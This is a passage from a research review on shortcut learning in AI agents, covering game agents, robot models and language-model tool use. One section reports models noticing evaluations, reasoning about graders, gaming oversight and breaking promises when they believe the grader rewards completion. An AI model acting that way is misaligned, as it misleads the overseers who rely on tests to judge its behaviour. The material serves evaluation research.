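The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly changed different things. Averaged over six multiple-choice sets, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for Claude and at most 1.2 for each open model, but by 5.7 for GPT-5. The worst word-level edit, such as a typo or a split word, lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points. These figures overstate the typical loss because they use the worst edit in each group. A misspelt question may also lower accuracy simply because it is harder to read, without any learned link between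 typos and a rewarded answer. Letting Claude reason before answering raised its accuracy but reduced its average loss from word-level edits only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

A judge also adds its own inconsistency, which *JudgeSense* (2026) argues researchers should measure before relying on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two judge prompts with the same meaning on only 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on only 7. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results from two different judges.

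Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that adding questions can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. More questions narrow the interval but don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge or the wording of its prompt, so the interval narrows around a wrong value. Testing a cue with several judges and judge prompts reduces this risk.

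The amount of noise also depends on what the investigator measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 11% of the variance in originality, but 34% of the variance in fluency (the number of ideas produced), to differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. An estimate of noise for final answers may therefore be wrong for tool calls or the length of reasoning.

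### Bias, variance and an unrecorded cue

Errors can be split in a similar way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent lean towards a particular wrong answer, and variance is scatter between attempts. One study calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It sampled at least 30 responses per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions.

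The share of variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This may be partly because harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had a larger share of variance, with little difference in accuracy. As the Qwen3 models got bigger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

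The errors a cue causes can count as bias or variance, depending on what the experimenter keeps fixed. Suppose searching is always a mistake for the invented agent, and half the questions carry the tag. The agent's average squared error is then 0.5. If the same questions carry the tag in every repeat, the variance is 0.0475, or 9.5% of the error, and the agent looks consistently wrong on some questions. If the experimenter instead adds the tag at random in each repeat, the variance is 0.25, or 50% of the error, and the same agent looks incoherent.

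Hägele and colleagues gave each attempt at the science and general-knowledge questions a different random set of worked examples, so a misleading cue in those examples would add to the variance, while one in the question itself would add to the bias. They did not look for such cues or for the mechanism behind the trend, so a high share of variance does not rule out a regular response to something in the prompt.

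When o4-mini's answers were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, but bias stayed the same. A majority vote would therefore not help the invented agent. With five votes per question, it would search on 99.9% of tagged questions and 0.1% of the others, so it would follow the shortcut more consistently.

### Signs of being tested

Many frontier models respond to signs that a prompt is a test, so their behaviour in an evaluation can be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of OpenAI's o3. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, such as how someone will grade the answer.

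During reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, with no safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming, which rose steadily in a scenario about falsifying logs while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. In another scenario, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Its talk of evaluation increased over training, but not when a score below the threshold would block deployment, so that the model had no reason to underperform.

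Later models show the same tendency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated internal coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests for deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, the figure was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about whether the model is aligned.

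In the coding simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, and Sol received 73. Among tasks where neither model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Awareness of being evaluated is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, though a model may have been aware without writing it down.

OpenAI also distinguishes metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. Another model judges this by reading the written reasoning, which OpenAI notes cannot establish cause. A matched pair gives more direct evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to its prompts saying that they were part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested.

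A model's apparent awareness that it is being tested may depend on a surface cue. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* varied a prompt's format and its origin separately, two open models that had seemed able to tell test prompts from real ones did no better than about chance. They correctly classified over 90% of test prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the real-use prompts in that format, so they were mostly detecting the format.

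### Changed reasoning or skipped reasoning?

Test awareness meets two of the three conditions for a cue-conditioned shortcut. Signs of a test change the action, and the right action, such as reporting a log honestly, does not depend on them. The third condition is that the general procedure did not decide the case. A model that writes a page about what the grader probably wants and then acts accordingly has reasoned at length about a different question, which is closer to sound reasoning towards a wrong goal than to a shortcut.

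*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) presents evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its behaviour. In a safety test, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. The difference was 24 to 46 percentage points. Zhuang and Aranguri then took responses that didn't mention testing and inserted an opening passage into the reasoning. Ten of the 11 passages shifted compliance in the predicted direction. The model's interpretation of the test therefore affected its action, which a fixed response to test-like prompts would not explain.

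In other cases, a model might still have a fixed response, such as refusing anything formatted like a safety benchmark and writing a justification afterwards. One way to distinguish this from reasoning about the grader is to keep the signs of a test and change what the model believes the grader rewards. The model's action should then change if it reasons about the grader, but not if its response is fixed.

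Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, directly changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, which told one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. They didn't put this in the prompt because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. Copies of a late o3 checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when they believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% when they believed it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's choice therefore depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader.

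### What inconsistency says about abilities and aims

An agent may fail when a cue is present even though it has the ability being tested. It may also succeed without that ability, either because the cue supplies the answer, as it did for Clever Hans, or because it guesses correctly, which happens a quarter of the time on a four-option question. An overall success rate of 50% could come from an agent that has half learned the task, one that guesses between two options, or one that does the task well unless a cue appears. Repeated trials and matched pairs can distinguish these cases.

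Inconsistent actions can also come from a consistent aim. An aim of satisfying the grader would explain why one of the late o3 copies kept its promise and the other broke it, but an observer who did not know what the copies believed might conclude that the model had no settled attitude to honesty. Conversely, consistent good behaviour does not show that an agent has the intended aim. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that follows its developers' wishes and one that tries to satisfy the grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

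## Altering games and robot tasks to expose the cue

Matched pairs are harder to build for an agent that acts over time. If hiding an object changes the agent's first move, what it sees afterwards changes too, and the two runs soon have little in common. Investigators therefore compare single decisions from the same starting point, or the results of whole episodes. In both cases, they alter the suspected cue and see whether performance collapses. They avoid making the task harder, so that difficulty cannot explain a collapse.

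The alteration can take several forms, which support different conclusions:

- Hiding the cue shows whether the agent can do without it. A collapse suggests that the agent has no working alternative, at least in that scene. Good performance does not rule out a shortcut, because the agent may have fallen back on its general procedure.
- Moving the true target away from the cue shows which of them the agent follows. The investigator has to record where the agent goes, since an agent that wanders about also gets a low score.
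- Freezing the cue leaves it in view but stops it from carrying information. The screen then looks more like the training scenes than it does when the cue is missing.
- Crossing pairs each cue with a task that it did not accompany in training. The cues and the tasks are all familiar, and a shortcut predicts one particular wrong action. The ice in the Frozen T-Maze had a similar effect, because it put the agent in the row that normally went with the other signal.

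### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. In the Atari version that researchers commonly use, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had an agent play randomly for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions in every tenth frame. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996, so an agent can infer the ball's height almost perfectly from the paddle. The paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen.

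The researchers found this shortcut by using a type of agent whose decisions people can read. It receives a list of objects, calculates relations such as the distances between them, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In one Pong position, the agent based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

Researchers often use importance maps to inspect agents that learn from pixels. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that affect the network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made theirs by blurring one small patch at a time and measuring how much the output changed. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, yet as the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability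 and had overfitted to that opponent.

The maps that Delfosse and colleagues obtained looked more reassuring because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect for a competent player, but a map shows only that an object matters, not how the player uses it. A player might use the opponent's position to aim past it or to work out where the ball is, and the map would highlight the opponent's paddle in either case. Greydanus and colleagues also planted an artificial cue, a row of pixels at the top of the screen that encoded an expert's preferred move, and their maps helped non-experts recognise agents that relied on it. That cue was easier to spot because a proper player has no reason to look there.

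Delfosse and colleagues then took agents trained on ordinary Pong and tested them in two altered versions, one where the opponent is invisible but still plays and one where it stops moving after returning the ball. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. In the ordinary game, the pixel-based agents averaged 16.4 and the decision-tree agents 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play. With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent did about as badly as random play. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) shows one position where the agent chose the right move when it could see the opponent, but went down and missed the ball when it could not.

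The game is still playable when the opponent is hidden. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new decision-tree agents, which scored an average of 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play the version with the hidden opponent.

The correlation also misled a program that Dillies and colleagues wrote to recover the rules from the game's memory. The program equated the opponent's speed with the ball's, because that rule was simpler than the true one and nearly always right. They propose, as one remedy, having the program change the ball's speed and check what happens to the opponent, which is the same kind of test as altering the game for an agent.

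### Simpler versions of Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this approach to 17 Atari games. They made 32 alterations by overwriting the games' memory during play. Most were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The pixel-based agents were trained only on the original games, using PPO, DQN, three successors to DQN, or IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of the agent at once. The table gives some of the results for three methods, with each score averaged over the middle half of 30 episodes.

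| Game and alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
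| Breakout: all blocks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

In Pong, five of the six methods went from winning to losing heavily when the opponent was frozen. IMPALA scored only slightly less, so agents can learn to play Pong without depending on the opponent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, most agents almost stopped scoring once the traffic stood still.

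To check that the altered games were no harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online and gave each of them one of 15 games. The participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version for 15. Average human performance rose in 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the alteration added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. On the same alterations, IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 games, and the other pixel-based agents generally lost more. The decision-tree agents did better, losing less than 30% in nine games.

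These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers chose the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so they are not a fair sample of possible changes. Everyone also played the altered version last, so part of the human improvement may come from practice, whereas the agents could not learn during the test.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but some of the drops have other explanations. In Boxing, the pixel-based agents may have failed to recognise their own boxer in a new colour. An agent that saw only the outlines of objects scored 96 with either colour. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, as Delfosse and colleagues point out. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys loses that source of points when they are removed, so the flawed reward can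 explain the drop without a misleading cue. The Pong result is stronger evidence of a shortcut because the researchers first measured the correlation and then altered exactly that.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents could handle levels they had not seen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained with the coin always at the far right generally ran past it when it was elsewhere.

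Success rates alone can hide this behaviour, because an agent heading for the end of a level often runs into the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the usual way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their examples, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in view behind it.

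*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also investigated what the agent was heading for. The agent had two trained parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave much higher values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

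Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents much less likely to miss it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could collect them anywhere. Some tasks need more variety in training. In a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

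### Colour, shape and the random seed

Another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents. They also put an invisible object in the maze. An agent heading for the line stepped on this object by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

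Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. A computer image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can also detect a green line, so it may appear to prefer the line's shape when it is following the colour. On a black background, roughly as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, although many had no strong preference. Their training differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels.

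An investigator can show that an agent follows a cue and still be wrong about what the cue is. The result may also apply only to the agent tested, not to others trained the same way. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Robots that follow the scene

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model relies on a detail of the scene instead of the instruction. They trained each model on two tasks, each with its own visual cue. In the LIBERO simulator, for example, the instruction determined which of two bowl positions the robot should reach for, and the camera angle differed between the tasks. A model could choose the right position from the camera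 angle without using the instruction.

The crossed test combined the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. Success meant completing the instructed task. The shortcut rate was the share of all crossed episodes in which the robot attempted the task cued by the camera angle, judged by which bowl position the gripper was nearer to when it first closed. Both measures are needed because a robot can fail without following the cue.

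The remedy, called task scrubbing, leaves the images themselves unchanged. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the network's visual features. The part of the network that produces these features receives the opposite training signal, which pushes it to make the classifier fail. The training loss is

L = L_action + w × L_task

where L_action measures errors in the robot's movements, L_task measures the classifier's errors, and w sets the strength of scrubbing. The sign of the second term's gradient is reversed before it reaches the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues could still identify the task from these features after training. They think the method works because the features keep shifting during training, which makes the instruction the steadier guide.

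The table gives percentages before and after scrubbing for the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three training runs. "Usual success" is the success rate on the combinations of instruction and angle used in training.

| Model | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | Usual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 |
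| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

All the models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine whether a shortcut formed. Scrubbing worked least well on π0.5, where one of three runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%. Penalising the models for attending to the images was less effective than scrubbing and left π0 with a shortcut rate of 68%.

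In a second simulator, the cue was the background colour, and four of the five models tested had shortcut rates of 100%. Scrubbing reduced the rate to zero in three of these models and to 39% in the fourth, π0.5. But usual success fell from 97% to 57% for π0.5 and from 95% to 50% for SmolVLA-VLM.

The researchers also trained a real robot to place a cup on the left or right. In training, purple cups went left and green ones right, and a blue towel lay in the background of the purple-cup demonstrations. SmolVLA-V1 followed these cues in all 40 crossed trials before scrubbing and followed the instruction in all 40 afterwards. After scrubbing, SmolVLA's success rate in crossed trials rose from 47.5% to 92.5%, and its shortcut rate fell from 27.5% to zero. Each result comes from a single training run.

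Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of scrubbing for each model and simulator partly based on success in the crossed test, so the reported improvements may be somewhat overstated. A developer who doesn't know the cue can't run that test, and the researchers have no reliable way to choose the strength from ordinary training conditions. They also tested only pairs of tasks, so the method's effect on a robot that has learned hundreds of tasks is unknown.

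### A skipped procedure or a wrong goal?

An investigator must show that an agent has a working procedure before claiming that the agent skips it. The clearest test would compare the same agent under three conditions: no cue, a cue that agrees with the task, and a cue that conflicts with it. An agent that skips its procedure when cued should succeed in the first two conditions and do the cued task in the third. An agent that never learned the procedure should fail without a cue. An agent with a wrong goal that doesn't depend on the cue should head for the same target in all three conditions.

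By this standard, the Pong agents look more like Clever Hans than like the refund agent described earlier. With the opponent hidden, they showed no sign of tracking the ball instead. They may have been able to track it when the opponent was visible, and hiding the opponent may have disrupted that ability too. Hiding the ball and leaving the opponent visible would show whether the opponent's position is enough for good returns, but neither of the altered versions that Delfosse and colleagues tested does this.

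The CoinRun agent fits the description of a wrong goal better. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a formal test of whether pursuit of some reward explains an agent's path better than a fixed rule for choosing moves. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. This separates a wrong goal from a lack of ability, but an agent that competently goes wherever a cue points would also count as pursuing a goal, so researchers would still need to compare its paths with and without the cue. Blocking the usual route would also help, because an agent trying to reach a place should find another way there, whereas one that has only learned to move right may keep pushing against the obstacle.

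The real-robot results come closest to showing a network skipping a procedure it can carry out. When the cup colour and the towel both indicated the wrong task, the unscrubbed SmolVLA did the instructed task in 47.5% of trials and attempted the cued one in 27.5%. The same network therefore seems able to follow the instruction but sometimes follows the scene instead. Separate results for left and right would be needed to rule out a preference for one side when cue and instruction disagree. A scene with neither cue would be a more direct test, but the crossed design has two cue states, neither of them neutral.

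### Is the altered game merely unfamiliar?

An agent might fail an altered game only because it has never seen anything like it. The human results don't rule this out. They show that the altered games are no harder for people, but people already know that a parked car is safe to walk past.

A useful control is to change something as conspicuous as the suspected cue that should not matter, as some of the Atari alterations do. In Breakout, turning all the blocks red did not harm PPO, whereas turning the paddle and ball red reduced its score from 391 to 4, so a visible change is not enough by itself to confuse this agent. But DQN lost almost 90% of its score in Space Invaders when the shields moved by three pixels, a change that people may not notice. Unless DQN was using the shields as landmarks, unfamiliarity alone can apparently cause a collapse as large as the one in Pong. The Pong tests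 have no matching control, such as hiding the score display instead of the opponent.

Another control is to train a comparison agent without the misleading correlation and then test it on scenes that are just as new to it. CoinRun comes closest to this. The agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins further left, where it had never seen one, so an unfamiliar coin position does not by itself cause failure. The retrained Pong agents are weaker evidence because they never received the opponent's position, so hiding the opponent did not change their input.

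The most informative control is to predict the specific mistake. A confused robot may fail in many ways, but one that follows the scene should carry out the cued task. The shortcut rate measures how often this happens, so it can distinguish models with equally poor scores. In the simulator with coloured backgrounds, SmolVLA and π0 both succeeded in at least 94% of the usual trials and at most 5% of the crossed ones. π0 attempted the cued task in every crossed trial, which unfamiliarity alone would not explain. SmolVLA never attempted it, so its failures need another explanation.

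The same approach would work in Pong if the opponent were changed to follow the ball from 20 pixels too low. An agent that copied the opponent should then miss by going too low, whereas a confused one should miss in both directions. The game score doesn't show the direction of a miss, so the investigator would have to record the paddle's position at each one. Pfungst used this kind of test on Clever Hans when he deliberately mistimed the stop signal.

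## Testing a language-model agent with matched prompts

Matched pairs are easier to build for a language model, because a few characters added to a prompt can serve as the cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang and colleagues planted a cue in an agent's training data, then used matched pairs to measure how often the agent acted on it. Because they controlled the training, they could also compare this agent with others trained without the cue.

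### A tag that predicts a web search

Yang and colleagues gave web search and Python tools to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath. In each run with a cue, they added a tag to one kind of question. Three tags suggest searching (a web-index label, a reference label and an answer tag), and three suggest programming (a code label, the word "Cell" and a Unix file path). None of the tags changes what a question requires.

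Training consisted of 30 steps in *VerlTool* (2025), a framework for reinforcement learning with tools. The algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of attempts at each question, eight in this case, and calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. A judge model, GPT-5 Nano, gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each step used 64 questions, and training covered each of the 1,000 questions only about twice.

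An invented example shows how the tag could gain influence. Suppose the agent searches the web in four of its eight attempts at a tagged factual question. Three of those four attempts are right, but only one of the other four is. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The advantages total +2 for the attempts with a search and −2 for those without, so training makes searching more likely on similar prompts. But the prompt contains both a factual question and a tag, and the reward contains no information about which of them made searching worthwhile.

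Like the crossed tests for robots, this test paired a familiar cue with the wrong task, by putting the tag on mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues define a tool call as spurious if a superficial feature of the prompt triggers it and the task does not need the tool. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent trained with the web-index tag had a search rate of 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it, a cue effect of 39.2 percentage points. In the formula given earlier, this corresponds to a gate of about 0.4 if the shortcut always leads to a search. The answer tag had a smaller effect, of 9.5 points on GSM8K and 21.7 on DeepMath.

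### What the controls rule out

An odd tag might prompt a search by its wording alone, so Yang and colleagues also tested the model before training. In the comparison with programming tags, its search rate on mathematics problems never exceeded 0.4%. Training in tool use might also make an agent search more whenever a prompt looks unusual. To check this, they trained an agent on the same questions without tags and added tags only at test time. This agent's search rate stayed at or below 2.4%, and on DeepMath it searched slightly less with a programming tag than without one.

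They then swapped the tags, putting programming tags on factual questions and search tags on mathematics problems. The table shows how each combination affected calls to the tool the questions did not need.

| Tag | Questions tagged in training | Needless calls measured | Cue effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Factual | Web searches on mathematics | Up to 39.2 |
| Programming | Factual | Web searches on mathematics | 0.0 to 3.5 |
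| Search | Mathematics | Python on factual questions | −1.2 to 2.2 |
| Programming | Mathematics | Python on factual questions | No shortcut |

The swap shows that a tag does not gain a strong influence merely by accompanying one kind of question. Yang and colleagues treat the 3.5-point effect of the word "Cell" as ordinary variation. However, the same word lowered the search rate of the agent trained without tags by 2.2 points, so its effect differs by 5.7 points between the two agents. The agent trained with tags may have learned a weak shortcut in this case too.

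### Must the agent be good at using the tool?

Yang and colleagues propose that a shortcut forms only once the agent can use the tool reliably. Training without tags raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 25.4% to 55.2%, but accuracy on DeepMath fell from 58.2% to 56.4%. The agent had apparently learned to search well but gained nothing from Python. None of the tags on mathematics problems then led it to run Python needlessly.

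This fits the explanation, but the researchers only observed the agent's competence rather than varying it, and the tool and the subject changed along with it. Another possibility is that Python did not help enough on these problems to earn extra reward. If attempts that run code are right no more often than the others, GRPO gives running code no advantage on average, so there is no rewarded action for a tag to predict. This could happen even if the agent is very good with Python, because it may be able to solve the problems without it.

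To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could teach the agent Python thoroughly on other problems and then tag two sets of questions, one where Python raises accuracy and one where it doesn't. If competence with Python is enough to create a shortcut, both sets should produce one. If calling Python must also earn extra reward, only the first set should.

### Must the tag match the tool?

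The other proposed explanation is that a tag has a larger effect when its meaning matches the rewarded tool. On factual questions, search tags produced large effects and programming tags produced small ones, although the agent had learned to search in both cases. But this comparison changes the tag as well as the match, so the three search tags may just be more noticeable than the three programming tags. If the match matters, programming tags should also have larger effects than search tags when Python is the rewarded tool. The experiment couldn't test this because the agent never learned to benefit from Python.

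Evidence from another task suggests that meaning strengthens a cue but isn't essential. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to rate the quality of images. They added text to the prompts that matched high or low human ratings on about 90% of the training images. For comparison, other models saw the same text shuffled at random across the images. The researchers then switched the text while keeping the image the same, and measured the change in the model's rating on a five-point scale:

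| Text that varied | Before training | After training with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| A neutral sentence, repeated eight times or given once | −0.03 | 0.59 |
| "Good" or "bad" image source | 0.24 | 1.36 |
| Preliminary rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.37 |

In the models trained with shuffled text, every shift was below 0.01. An arbitrary letter therefore gained some influence when it predicted the reward, though the cues that stated quality had much more. The model already responded to those cues before training. Training strengthened that response when the text was informative and almost removed it when the text was shuffled.

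The two experiments may be compatible. A rating can move by a tenth of a point, but an agent either searches or doesn't, so a weak cue might raise the search rate only from 1% to 3%, which is easy to mistake for noise.

Li and colleagues also removed the text altogether. The models trained with the letter or the repeated sentence ranked images about as well as their controls. The rank correlation with human ratings was lower for models trained with source descriptions (0.78) or preliminary ratings (0.76) than for the controls (0.82). Training with a strong cue may thus leave an agent with a weaker general procedure, as well as leading it to skip that procedure when the cue is present.

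### How strong must the correlation be?

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer tag predicted a factual question. At 100%, every tagged training question was factual. At 50%, half the tagged questions were mathematics problems, so the tag was familiar but uninformative. The table shows the percentage-point changes when they added the tag to a mathematics problem.

| Correlation | DeepMath: searches | DeepMath: accuracy | GSM8K: searches | GSM8K: accuracy |
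|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | −8.6 | +9.5 | −11.8 |
| 90% | +12.1 | −1.6 | +9.0 | −5.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | −3.6 | +8.4 | −2.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | −5.4 | 0.0 | −3.2 |
| 50% | +2.1 | −5.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

The effect on searching largely disappears when the correlation drops from 80% to 70%, but each row comes from a single training run with one random seed. If chance alone had determined which three of the six runs developed a shortcut, there would be a 1 in 20 probability of it being the three with the highest correlations. This is reasonable evidence that correlation matters, but weak evidence of where the threshold lies. Another seed or tag could shift the threshold, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether it applies to other cues and larger training runs.

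Two other studies show how much behaviour can vary between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Across three seeds of one recipe, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form between 3% and 41% of the time. Runs can also behave differently when their accuracy is similar. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but the length of their answers varied by about 12%.

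The evidence for the shortcut is stronger than the evidence for the threshold, because the shortcut appeared in separate runs with the web-index tag and with the answer tag at three levels of correlation. The effect size of 39.2 points is less certain, because it is the largest among several single runs.

### What final answers would have shown

Ordinary test questions lack the tag, so they would not have revealed a problem with the agent trained at 100% correlation. Without the tag, that agent scored 57.4% on DeepMath and 93.4% on GSM8K, slightly above the 56.4% and 90.0% scored by the agent trained without tags.

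With the tag, its accuracy fell by 8.6 and 11.8 points, so a developer who compared final answers across matched pairs would have noticed a problem. The other runs are less clear. At 90% correlation, the tag raised the DeepMath search rate by 12.1 points and lowered accuracy by 1.6. At 70%, accuracy fell by the same 1.6 points, but the search rate did not change. The accuracies in these tables are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 questions per test set. If so, without the paired answers to each question, each DeepMath difference has a margin of error of about 6 points.

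A tag can also change accuracy without a trained shortcut. Before training, the web-index tag lowered accuracy on a second set of factual questions, 2Wiki, from 27.8% to 9.6%, and the reference label raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 25.4% to 40.4%. Python use changed by only 0.1 and 2.3 points respectively, so needless Python use does not explain these shifts. The tags evidently affected the answers in some other way, so a change in accuracy after training is hard to interpret without the same comparison before training.

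A change in an agent's behaviour may not show in its final answers at all. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, gave an agent a simulated door to open and a list showing which key worked. The agent could inspect the key first, but that only repeated the information on the list. It made this redundant check in 14 of 48 layouts, but in none when a short exchange about penguins being birds came before the same request. It opened the door in every session and used the same key in both versions of each layout, so a grader who scored only whether the door opened would have missed all 14 differences. Nothing is known about how training might have linked unrelated chat to skipping a check, so this is evidence of sensitivity to context and not of a learned shortcut.

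### A penalty for needless calls

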